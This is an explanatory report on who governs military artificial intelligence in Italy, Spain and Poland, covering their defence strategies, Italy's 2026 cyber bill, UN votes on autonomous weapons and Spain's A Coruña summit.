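# Who leads military AI in Italy, Spain and Poland

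## The offices that decide on military AI and the rules the three countries share

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work for armed forces that used to need a person's eye or judgement, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, spotting an intruder on a network, predicting when an engine will fail or steering a missile. Italy, Spain and Poland each have a written strategy for it. All three belong to the European Union and to NATO (Italy since 1949, Spain since 1982, Poland since 1999), so their ministers attend many of the same meetings and work under much of the same law. But they divide decisions about military AI differently at home, and they have voted differently at the United Nations.

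Five kinds of office matter in each country.

- The defence minister answers to parliament for the armed forces, approves AI policy and the money for it, and helps settle what the government will support abroad.
- The owner of the AI strategy, a civilian directorate in some ministries and a military staff in others, drafts the plan, ranks its priorities and follows up on whether the services carry them out.
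- The cyber command defends the forces' networks and conducts operations in cyberspace, so it has a large say in which AI tools run on those networks.
- The armaments directorate turns a military requirement into a contract. It writes the technical conditions, including any on human control, and accepts or refuses the finished product.
- The defence research body chooses which experiments and prototypes to pay for, usually well before anyone has decided to buy.

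The office responsible for military AI varies by country. Poland has put AI under its cyber command, while civilians lead the Spanish strategy. The foreign ministry usually speaks for a country in arms control talks. A position stated there belongs to the government as a whole, and the defence minister may have been only one of several people who shaped it.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

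Most of the international debate about military AI concerns autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

A crew might launch a small attack drone towards a stretch of road behind the front, with instructions to circle for forty minutes and strike any tank. Image-recognition software checks the camera feed, and the drone dives when the software finds a close enough match. This is an autonomous weapon because nobody looks at the picture first. If the drone instead sent the picture back and waited for a crew member to approve the strike, it would fall outside the definition, even with the same airframe, camera and warhead. An inspector could not tell the two versions apart by looking at the drone on the ground.

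Published definitions differ slightly in emphasis. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes weapons that select targets and apply force based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes weapons that engage targets "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack", which makes it clearer that a person may well have authorised the mission as a whole. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

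Human control is the requirement that people keep enough judgement over a weapon's use to be accountable for it. The drone's crew exercised some control by choosing the road, the time limit and the type of target, and they may have kept a radio link to call the drone back. One view is that such choices are enough if the crew knows the area and the software is reliable. Another is that somebody must be able to judge the particular strike, because the software may mistake a tractor for a tank, or the tank's crew may be trying to surrender. States dispute how much control is enough, and phrases such as "meaningful human control" leave the amount undefined.

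The leading proposal for turning this into law is the two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. The ban would cover a drone that attacked any moving person and could not tell soldiers from civilians. The tank-hunting drone would probably be legal within limits on where and how long it flies, what it attacks and who supervises it. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) points out that the UN's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument built this way.

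### What already binds the three

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war applies to them. Italy, Spain and Poland are all parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of that protocol requires a state that studies, develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result.

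The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for makers and users of AI according to risk, adds very little to the rules on military AI. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, so the tank-hunting drone needs no assessment under the Act. The legislators' reasons, given in the recitals, are that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

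The exclusion covers only AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a civil protection agency, the system has a dual use and the company must meet the Act's requirements for it. A military system later used in policing or disaster relief also comes under the Act, at least for that work. An army's use of a civilian product for defence stays outside the Act. Because the exclusion depends on the purpose and not on who uses the system, the Act still applies to AI that Italy's Carabinieri and Spain's Guardia Civil use for everyday police work, even though both forces have military status.

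The European Defence Fund, with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, pays for joint research and development by companies and institutes in several EU member states. Its founding regulation rules out support for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection of targets and the decision to engage them in strikes against humans. The rule covers only strikes against people, requires only that human control be possible, and still allows funding for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. It restricts what the Fund can support, so a government that developed a barred weapon with its own budget would not break it.

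NATO defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The allies kept the principles when they revised the strategy in July 2024, and paid more attention to generative AI and shared testing. Lawfulness means that the tank-hunting drone must comply with national and international law, including the law of war. Responsibility and accountability mean that identifiable people answer for what it does. Explainability and traceability mean that reviewers can understand how its software works and where the data came from. Reliability means that the drone has a defined task and is tested against it throughout its life. Governability means that people can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Bias mitigation means reducing errors that unrepresentative data may have introduced.

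These are political commitments that no court enforces, and each ally judges its own compliance. They also rest on less agreement than they did in 2021. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that the alliance's cohesion on AI depended on American leadership, and that the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy in order to compete with China. It cites a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most advanced models, and a new Pentagon strategy with similar aims. ICDS adds that Europeans had assumed AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to meet the common principles. All three countries buy American weapons, so their armaments directorates may now have to check this themselves.

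### The Geneva decision and the UN votes

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced successive versions of a draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 76 states were willing, as of 4 September 2026, to negotiate on the basis of that draft, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

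Before the conference that had to decide the next step, seven countries proposed opening negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Italy, Spain and Poland were not among them. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but there was no consensus because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

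The parties reached the compromise early on Saturday 21 November 2026. They agreed to start developing international rules and gave themselves two years to do it. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries' proposals could end up binding or optional. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but granted that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners called the new mandate watered down. The immediate effect on the three defence ministries is small. They have until 2028 to influence a text, and until then their own policies govern what they build and buy.

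The differences between the three countries are easier to see in the UN General Assembly, because it holds public votes. Its resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | Result | Italy | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
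| 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Abstained |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The first two rows come from the UN General Assembly's official roll calls, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the states that opposed or abstained. Italy and Spain are in neither group, so they either voted yes or were absent, and a yes vote is much more likely. The 2026 total comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is for the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which comes before the full Assembly's vote, and does not indicate whether Poland abstained a third time.

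Poland abstained in 2024, while Italy and Spain voted yes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, all on or near NATO's eastern edge, also abstained, as did Ukraine. All of these abstaining countries had voted yes in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) remarked that many of the states that abstained had been investing heavily in military AI, though that is equally true of several states that voted yes. Poland abstained again in 2025, but none of those neighbours did. It was the only EU member to abstain, and Türkiye was the only other NATO member.

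The texts changed from year to year, so the votes are harder to read as a simple measure of support. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution dropped the mandate for consultations and called on the parties to the Geneva convention to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Poland abstained on both. But on the day of the 2025 vote, the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and none of the three countries voted against it or abstained.

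A country can also vote yes with limited enthusiasm. Stop Killer Robots' list of co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution included Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta, but none of the three. Italy and Spain take an active part in the Geneva talks. Automated Decision Research counted both, but not Poland, among the 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session.

### The Rennes centre and the E5

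The countries are grouped differently on practical cooperation, with Italy and Poland together and Spain apart. France is setting up an International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) in Rennes, Brittany. It will work on developing and evaluating military AI and on interoperability, meaning that one ally's systems can work with another's, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026).

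Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared their intention to join France in a planned centre for AI in defence at a founding conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November 2026. The French defence ministry's statement, relayed by Anadolu Agency in The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026), mentions sharing best practice, anticipating technical advances and learning from operations. The aim is to speed up the use of AI in support of military operations, as the dpa-AFX report in onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026) also notes. The centre would not be a regulator, and the announcement gives it no authority over what its members build.

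The participating countries intend to join the centre but are not yet members, and they have yet to draft its founding texts. France hopes the centre will be fully operational during 2027 and wants NATO to recognise it, according to Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026). A month before the conference, La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that France had won support from Britain, Germany and Italy despite early American resistance, and that the 2027 opening depended on NATO approval by Christmas.

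Spain was not among the five countries in the November announcement, but this is weak evidence of opposition, because the United Kingdom was also absent despite its reported backing in October. It is not established whether France invited Spain. The French ministry says the centre remains open to other "like-minded nations", which would allow Spain to join later.

Spain is also outside the E5, the group in which the defence ministers of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom coordinate. Their statement of 26 October 2026, published by the UK Ministry of Defence as *E5 Defence Ministers' Statement* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, the ministers promise closer cooperation between defence industries on "common and standardised requirements" and ask that EU defence initiatives complement NATO and avoid duplicating it. If the five ministers take up military AI, the Italian and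 Polish ministers will take part in the discussions, while Spain's minister will have to work through NATO, the EU or direct talks with the others.

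## Italy: the minister's 2026 strategy and the new powers of the defence chief

Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister since October 2022, directs military AI largely through documents he signs. In 2026 he approved an AI strategy in January and a digital strategy in April, and set the ministry's spending priorities in July. These already apply inside the ministry. In August he presented the cabinet with a bill that would give the chief of the defence staff new powers over networks and data. The bill still needs votes in both houses of parliament.

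### The January strategy

Crosetto approved *AI and Defence*, the 2026 edition of the Italian Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, on 16 January, according to Carli's *A laboratory to test applications* (2026). In a short notice on its website, *Defence Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry calls AI "an essential strategic and political imperative" and promises to start at once and finish "within a limited timeframe".

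Decode39's *Italy puts AI at the center of national defense strategy* gives the most detailed account of the plan's four strands. The first is operations, where the ministry wants AI to support planning, speed up decisions and engagements, and protect forces in every domain from land to cyberspace. The second is office work, where software could support decisions and streamline routine processes. The third is training and research, including simulation and practice in working alongside machines. The fourth is industry, where the ministry hopes to draw on start-ups and smaller firms through partnerships and technology transfer. All four depend on skilled people, good data, secure networks and ministry-owned computing capacity.

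Two new bodies and a new fund are meant to carry out the plan. The AI Office (UIA in Italian) turns the minister's political direction into tasks and checks progress, which makes it the closest Italy has to an owner of the strategy. The Defence AI Laboratory (LIAD) builds and tests the tools. The fund would pay for technology development.

On weapons, the strategy commits the ministry to international humanitarian law, "meaningful human control" and clear command responsibility, but it does not specify how much control is meaningful. It also calls for faster engagements, and a person with two seconds to look at a drone's picture exercises less judgement than one with two minutes. The ministry will have to settle the trade-off between speed and control for each system, in the technical conditions of its contracts and in its legal reviews of new weapons.

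### The committee, the pilot projects and the laboratory

Crosetto told the Senate on 9 April that he had set up a committee to put the strategy into practice. Its first job was to assess and define the laboratory project. The machine-translated English version of Carli's report calls this body an "authorising committee", but its official Italian name and its chair remain unconfirmed.

Pilot projects would come next in decision support, command, logistics, maintenance and staff work. The staff work would use advanced models, presumably language models that help headquarters draft and summarise. None of these is a weapon that picks its own targets, but decision support comes closest, since software that ranks possible targets for a commander can influence a strike even when a person gives the order.

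The laboratory was due to be operational at the end of 2026. Crosetto described it as a permanent platform for testing AI and integrating it at the scale defence needs, which would make it more than a study centre. As of early December there was no confirmation that it had opened.

The prime minister's office has meanwhile taken more control of AI policy. In June it centralised the government's AI committee, which the defence ministry was to join, according to *Chigi centralizza comitato per IA* by the journalist Giacomo Salvini (2026). Crosetto therefore has a voice in national AI policy, but so do the civilian ministries.

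### Data first, and effects now

Crosetto signed the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Strategia digitale della Difesa* (2026) on 27 April. The strategy has three pillars: making better use of data, advanced connectivity, and security and operations in cyberspace. Its main idea is to shift the focus from connecting platforms to the data itself. A ship and an aircraft may share a radio link and still be unable to use each other's recordings, because the formats, labels or access rules differ. This is a bigger problem for AI than for people, since a model needs many comparable examples to learn from. The ministry warns that a shortfall in one pillar can create a weakness throughout its systems.

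Crosetto's July directive, the Italian Ministry of Defence's *Atto di indirizzo del Ministro della Difesa* (2026), starts the planning for the 2027 budget and the two years after it. He writes that AI, data, space and emerging technologies are redefining the balance of power between states, and that AI now amplifies the cyberattacks and manipulation aimed at Italy. He wants "effects now", and cheap systems that industry can produce quickly in large numbers to fight alongside the sophisticated ones.

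The directive also suggests how Crosetto weighs speed against sovereignty. The AI strategy aims for technological autonomy and deep control over AI systems. For satellite communications, he also wants an Italian and European capability in the long run, but until that exists he would rent capacity from an operator that already has a constellation. Italy may face the same choice with foreign AI models and computing power.

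### The August bill, step by step

The cabinet approved the bill, number 2028 in the Senate, on 4 August 2026. Its title translates roughly as "strengthening and adapting national defence capability". Much of it deals with cyberspace, careers and procurement. It matters for AI because it decides who controls the data, networks and research money that military AI needs.

Italy's military intelligence department, the Reparto informazioni e sicurezza, is renamed the Comando interforze Cyber Intel (joint cyber-intelligence command). The ministry had already reorganised the department, as De Robertis explains in *Dal Comando Cyber Intel ai fondi per la ricerca* (2026), so the bill mostly writes that change into the military code and the 2007 law on the intelligence services. The civilian intelligence agencies keep their powers.

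The bill defines a cyberspace of national interest for defence. It covers the ministry's hardware, software, data and connections, as well as sensors and control systems aboard military platforms, including those outside Italy. The minister sets and updates its boundary. It would probably include the image-recognition software in a military drone.

Within that space, the chief of the defence staff would become the ministry's cyber authority. He would organise and train the joint cyber personnel, issue common directives and raise the readiness of cyber units. He could also plan and conduct defensive cyber operations in peacetime, in Italy and abroad. The prime minister's office, the interior ministry, the intelligence services and the national cybersecurity agency would keep their existing responsibilities.

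The chief also becomes solely responsible for the ministry's data, and this provision may affect AI more than any other. The army, navy and air force each hold recordings from their own sensors, and the chief could order them to label and share these recordings in the same way. He could also slow a project by refusing access to the data.

To staff the cyber units, the bill creates a qualification for military cyber specialists. They sign up for five years and can extend by two years at a time, to a maximum of thirteen, with a bonus of €4,300 a year during each extension. The incentive fund starts at €1.57 million in 2027 and reaches €15 million a year from 2036. The ministry expects to have trained about 1,200 people by then, according to il Giornale's *La Difesa italiana cambia volto* (2026). The fund would be roughly €12,500 a year per person.

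In a video message to the ComoLake conference, reported by LaPresse, Crosetto proposed a force with civilian and military components that would be on duty around the clock. It would start with 1,200 to 1,500 people and then grow. The English text calls it a "national cyber weapon", almost certainly a translation of *arma*, which in Italian also means a branch of the armed forces. The bill would reach 1,200 people only after ten years, all of them military personnel.

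The research fund starts at €10 million a year from 2026 and can give grants for experimental development. It may be the fund the January strategy foresaw, although it covers military research in general. It is small compared with the European Defence Fund, which spends an average of more than €1 billion a year across the EU. The first year's money will be hard to spend because parliament has almost no time left to pass the bill in 2026. The bill also lets the ministry accept test results from accredited outside centres when its own centres are unavailable, and speeds up the purchase of prototypes.

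The bill's rules on unmanned craft cover naval and underwater systems as well as aircraft. De Robertis (2026) reported in *La Difesa italiana prepara una legge per cyber e sistemi autonomi* that the draft that went to cabinet clarified the responsibility of the armed forces and the Carabinieri for using these craft, and set the rules for operations in emergencies, crises and armed conflicts. An unmanned craft is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a pilot in a control room may fly it and fire its missiles. The reported provisions cover responsibility for the craft but do not specify how much of an attack software may decide.

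Some senators wanted to go further and in October tabled amendments on autonomous weapons and parliamentary control of defence investment, according to Zazoom's *Emendamenti al ddl sulla difesa* (2026). It is unclear whether the committee accepted the amendments on autonomous weapons.

The Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee approved the bill on 25 November, with the governing majority in favour and the opposition abstaining. Crosetto and the committee's chair, Maurizio Gasparri, said they had taken up some opposition proposals. According to Zazoom's *Difesa Crosetto accelera sul Ddl cyber* (2026), the government wanted a full Senate vote in December. By early December there was no confirmation that the vote had taken place. The Chamber of Deputies must then approve the same text. A second bill, on the size of the forces, will follow the 2027 budget.

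### Who holds the offices

| Office | Holder | Role in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Guido Crosetto | Approves the strategies, sets priorities and would draw the boundary of defence cyberspace |
| Chief of the defence staff | Unconfirmed for late 2026; General Luciano Portolano took office in October 2024 | Commands the joint structures; would become cyber authority and solely responsible for data |
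| Comando interforze Cyber Intel | Admiral Davide Berna | Military intelligence and a growing share of cyber work |
| Comando per le Operazioni in Rete (COR) | General Luciano Antoci | Runs and defends the forces' networks |
| National armaments director | Unconfirmed for late 2026; Admiral Giacinto Ottaviani held the post in 2025 | Buys equipment; would advise the minister on access to the research fund |
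| AI Office | Unconfirmed | Carries out the AI strategy |

A chief of the defence staff normally serves three years, which would keep Portolano in post until October 2027. Berna and Antoci testified on the bill on 6 October, according to Radio Radicale's *3ª Commissione Affari esteri e difesa del Senato* (2026). The listing used a version of the old name for Berna's command, so the new name was not yet in use everywhere.

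The COR is Italy's closest equivalent to the cyber commands of Spain and Poland, but Volpi (2026) writes in *Intelligence militare, chi tiene il filo del comando?* that some of its staff moved to the Cyber Intel command in the months before the bill. Volpi describes this as a merger of intelligence and cyber capability directly under the chief of the defence staff. The COR still had its own commander in October, so the merger was at most partial. It is unclear how the two commands now divide the work. This matters for AI because a tool that spots intruders could serve the COR as a network defence and the Cyber Intel command as a source of intelligence.

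No single body runs Italian defence research. Italy has no counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research (Italian Ministry of Defence, 2026). The armaments side of the ministry has long managed the national military research plan. A 2023 decree separated the armaments director's post from the secretary general's, leaving the director free to concentrate on equipment and industry. Under the bill, the minister would set the rules for access to the new fund by decree, after consulting the armaments director. The AI laboratory would add another centre, and its relationship to the armaments directorate is not yet clear.

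### The dispute over the cyber powers

Crosetto defended the bill before the Senate committee on 1 October. He argued that Italian defence law developed on the assumption that conflict was exceptional, plainly visible and confined to a certain place and time, and that this assumption no longer holds. According to Radiocor's *Difesa*, he said the requests behind the bill came from the military staffs, commanders in the field and serving personnel. He called the bill a starting point for preventing a wider gap between the speed of new threats and the speed of the ministry's reforms.

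Raffaele Volpi, a former chair of parliament's intelligence oversight committee, thinks the larger military role is right and overdue, and he praises the specialist scheme because private firms keep hiring away people the state has trained. He objects to the clause that leaves other bodies' powers intact. In his view, such clauses "close a negotiation" but provide no procedure for cases where two bodies have a legitimate claim to the same event. His example is a severed undersea cable in the Strait of Sicily, which could be a shipping accident, a hostile act or a problem of keeping services running. In the first hours, nobody can tell which. The national cybersecurity, intelligence and defence bodies would have overlapping jurisdictions, each with its own chain of responsibility.

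The lawyer Stefano Mele (2026), in *Il ruolo della Difesa nel cyberspazio*, criticises Article 7 for allowing "defensive" cyber operations without defining the term. It could cover only hardening systems, detecting attacks and restoring service, or it could also cover disrupting an attack at its source, on computers outside the military's perimeter. Mele favours the wider reading, with precise rules on authorisation and limits, arguing that a force that can only absorb attacks becomes a static target.

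Both objections matter more as software does more of the work. An AI agent that detects an intrusion could block the attacker's server within seconds, before a duty officer has decided whose incident it is or whether the server lies outside the perimeter. Somebody would have to answer those questions beforehand and build the answers into the agent's permissions. Crosetto's case for acting in peacetime is strong, and neither critic rejects it. But the committee stage was the natural place to define "defensive", and il Giornale's account of the approved text still describes the operations only as "defensive".

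In De Robertis's (2026) interview *La riforma della Difesa parte, ma il vero nodo restano le risorse*, Vincenzo Camporini, a former chief of the defence staff, calls the reform a first step whose success depends on building the new structures and recruiting the right skills. According to the interview's title, resources are the central problem, and the size of the research fund supports this.

### Italy's case on autonomous weapons and on EU and NATO rules

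At the Geneva talks, Italy, France and Germany have supported a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. The first tier would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully. This mainly spells out what states have already accepted, since the law of war forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Other autonomous weapons can be lawful if people keep control of them, and Italy prefers to regulate these rather than ban them. The January strategy takes the same position domestically by pairing human control with command responsibility.

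Italian diplomats have also defended the Geneva convention as the right forum, because it brings together diplomatic, legal and military expertise and includes the main military powers. The drawback is that its decisions require consensus. Italy has voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, but it did not join the seven countries that proposed opening treaty negotiations in 2026. It seems to want rules that the large military powers will sign, even if reaching agreement takes longer.

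The foreign ministry has reorganised for this kind of diplomacy. Its new directorate general for cyber issues and technological innovation also handles international AI policy, according to a paper by Geopolitica.info (2026) on the ministry's website. The directorate gives diplomats their own office for the subject, while Crosetto's ministry supplies military expertise.

In its April digital strategy, the defence ministry promises to follow EU and NATO guidelines. It admits that the overall framework is fragmented, but finds that allies are converging on shared standards, federated data and procurement that suits new technology. NATO's timetable gives Italy some near deadlines. The alliance plans to open a system in 2027 for sharing data among allies and industry, with particular attention to training data for AI, and wants at least a tenth of its own personnel to have advanced digital skills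 by 2030.

A separate, less optimistic paper by Geopolitica.info (2026) finds that the EU and NATO agree on principles but may clash over the timing of regulation, technological sovereignty and the scope of AI rules. As a member of both, Italy has to fit EU regulation and NATO's operational standards into one national strategy.

The AI Act excludes defence systems, but dual-use products must still comply when they are sold for non-military use. This matters to Italy because its strategy relies on start-ups and smaller firms that can rarely survive on military orders alone. A company might sell surveillance software to both the navy and the border police. The navy will want it to exchange data with allied ships, and the police version will have to meet the Act's requirements. The company can maintain two versions, which is expensive, or build one that meets both sets of requirements, which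 may delay the naval order. The system that works best with allied forces may also be American, while Crosetto's strategy calls for deep national control over the AI inside it.

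## Spain: a civilian-led strategy and the A Coruña summit

Italy's defence minister signs its AI strategy, but Spain's came from the secretary of state for defence, one level below the minister. This civilian post oversees the ministry's procurement, industrial policy, research and information systems. Margarita Robles has been Spain's defence minister since June 2018. In September 2026 she overtook Narcís Serra as the longest-serving defence minister of Spain's democracy, according to El Plural's *Robles se convierte en la ministra de Defensa más longeva* (2026). She was still representing Spain in Brussels in November, according to Ministerio de Defensa's *Robles aboga en Bruselas por la creación de la figura de Representante* (2026).

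### The 2023 strategy

The secretary of state issued the ministry's strategy for developing, introducing and using AI as Resolution 11197/2023. Spain summarised it in its April 2025 reply to the United Nations, *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones*. The strategy has four pillars: data management, AI infrastructure, research and innovation, and the training, recruitment and retention of skilled people. It aims to apply AI to operations, intelligence, logistics, cybersecurity and decision support.

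It also sets seven principles. Six correspond to NATO's principles of responsible use, and the seventh is privacy, which developers must respect from the design stage. Spain also makes some of the NATO principles more specific. Human responsibility requires every AI system to allow clear human supervision, and reliability requires each system to have an explicit and limited use. For example, the ministry could not test a drone for hunting tanks along a road and then simply use it to hunt lorries in a town.

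According to the UN reply, the ministry intends to check this by testing each system in an environment different from the one in which it learned, because a model can do well on familiar images and fail on new ones. Testers will also put the system under heavy load and changing conditions, and measure how far its behaviour drifts from what they allow. Audits continue throughout the system's life, and operators need a way to disconnect it. The reply lists data poisoning among the main risks, in which an adversary slips false examples into the training data so that the model makes mistakes.

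In April 2025 the ministry was still drafting its rules and a guide to good practice, and it was working towards having recognised bodies certify its AI. The armed forces had already added their own document, the Defence Staff's vision for AI of March 2024, which a course leaflet from the Spanish army (Ejército de Tierra) describes as the sequel to the ministry's strategy. The chief of the defence staff still cited the Spanish strategy as current in February 2026. Any later revision is unconfirmed. According to *Situation and trends in the use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the industry group Foro de Empresas Innovadoras, the ministry also had to update its broader defence technology strategy in 2025 or 2026. The group expected AI to figure heavily in it.

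### Who holds the offices

| Office | Holder, with latest confirmation | Role in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Margarita Robles (November 2026) | Sets the political line |
| Secretary of state for defence | Amparo Valcarce (February 2026) | Owns the AI strategy |
| Information systems centre (CESTIC) | Lieutenant General José María Millán (February 2026) | Runs the ministry's information systems; has a sub-directorate for information security and AI |
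| Directorate for defence industry strategy and innovation (DIGEID) | Lieutenant General Miguel Ivorra (February 2026) | Steers industrial policy and innovation |
| Armaments directorate (DGAM) | Unconfirmed for late 2026 | Buys weapons and equipment |
| Aerospace research institute (INTA) | Unconfirmed for late 2026 | Researches, tests and certifies aircraft, including drones |
| Chief of the defence staff | Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón (February 2026) | Sets out what the forces want from AI |
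| Joint Cyber Command | Vice Admiral Javier Roca (October 2025) | Defends military networks and operates in cyberspace |
| Defence Staff's AI reference centre | Enrique Ávila (October 2025) | Advises the military staff on AI |

The strategy is civilian-led only at the top, since lieutenant generals run two of the directorates under the secretary of state. Still, Spain divides responsibility between civilians and the military differently from Italy's August bill, which would make the chief of the defence staff solely responsible for data. In Spain, data management is a pillar of the secretary of state's strategy, and CESTIC is the most obvious body to carry it out. Soraya Artiles, who heads CESTIC's sub-directorate for information security and AI, presented Spain's plan for future capabilities at the A Coruña summit.

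The cyber command and the AI reference centre are on the military side, under López Calderón. Ávila argued at a Madrid conference in October 2025 that AI and cybersecurity had become inseparable, according to EMAD's *The Chief of Defence inaugurates the IADEF Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If so, his centre and Roca's command need the same data and networks as CESTIC, whose chain of command meets theirs only at the minister.

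The largest source of new funding is the Industrial and Technological Plan for Security and Defence, which the government announced in April 2025 at €10.471 billion. Almost a third was for telecommunications and cybersecurity, a category that includes AI, so AI alone gets much less. Ministerio de Defensa's *Defensa reitera su compromiso con la soberanía tecnológica y la seguridad* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Robles thanked the secretary of state's department for its work on the plan and promised to keep building up Spanish industry. COINCIDENTE, a programme that adapts civilian technology to military needs, can fund smaller experiments. It marked its fortieth year at a congress in Alicante in November 2026. There the secretary of state called for turning scientific knowledge into concrete capabilities, according to Ministerio de Defensa's *El XIII Congreso Nacional de I+D en Defensa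 y Seguridad* (2026).

### The summit in A Coruña

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The first two took place in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Spain's defence and foreign ministries organised the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. More than 1,000 people from about 85 delegations attended. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the summit as the point at which states would move from principles to practice.

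Storms kept Robles and Valcarce from the opening. Ivorra read out a speech in which Valcarce argued that the summit should be for application as well as reflection. According to Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), Robles told reporters that AI was essential in any scenario and that she wanted to make the most of the armed forces, but that "in these difficult times, the ethical dimension is paramount". She wanted a framework built on ethical values and the pursuit of peace.

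López Calderón set out the military case for AI. Sensors now cover the battlefield so densely that an enemy can find and hit almost any vehicle near the front, and they produce more data than staffs can process. AI can merge this data in near-real time and give each level of command what it needs. He also hopes it will partly make up for Spain's shortages of equipment and people, since people are the hardest resource to find. Predictive maintenance would keep more systems available, and simulation would improve training. He therefore called for sovereign capabilities that reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

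On the second day, officers from the army, navy and air force agreed that AI should support decisions and that commanders should not treat its recommendations as binding orders. Millán, who chaired their discussion, said that AI "does not replace human judgement, but it does amplify its consequences".

### What the final document asks of states

The summit's final document, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 paragraphs and no legal force. In it, REAIM (2026) asks states to build responsibility into a system from planning to retirement. For a weapon such as the tank-hunting drone, that would mean roughly the following.

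Before the drone enters service, the armed forces carry out a legal review and a risk assessment, and test it on the specific task it will perform. The soldiers who will operate it take part in development and train with it before using it in operations. Once it is in service, a clear chain of command shows who is responsible for each function, and the system keeps records that investigators can follow. The armed forces have procedures for reporting incidents and learning from them. They also need to update the risk assessment regularly as the drone and its surroundings change.

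The document says that decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the setting, the function, the technology and even the operator's fatigue. This is sensible engineering advice, but it gives a state wide freedom to decide that very little involvement is enough.

The document also encourages each country to appoint a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It suggests that countries voluntarily explain their policies and legal review methods to one another, visit one another's facilities, and consider crisis communications to prevent accidental escalation. It warns that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

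A global commission attached to REAIM made five core recommendations in 2025. The summit took up two, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The summit left out some of the most ambitious ideas: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a shared network of experts.

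### Who endorsed it, and what followed

Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. By 26 February, 40 had signed. A later, undated list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), contains 45 countries, including Italy but not Poland.

Poland's absence from the list is hard to interpret. The other EU members missing are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia. The first three border Russia, as Poland does, which suggests a shared reluctance to accept limits that Russia would ignore, but Ukraine, Finland and Romania endorsed the document. Not endorsing it also doesn't necessarily mean opposing rules, since Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are missing too, and all three later proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons.

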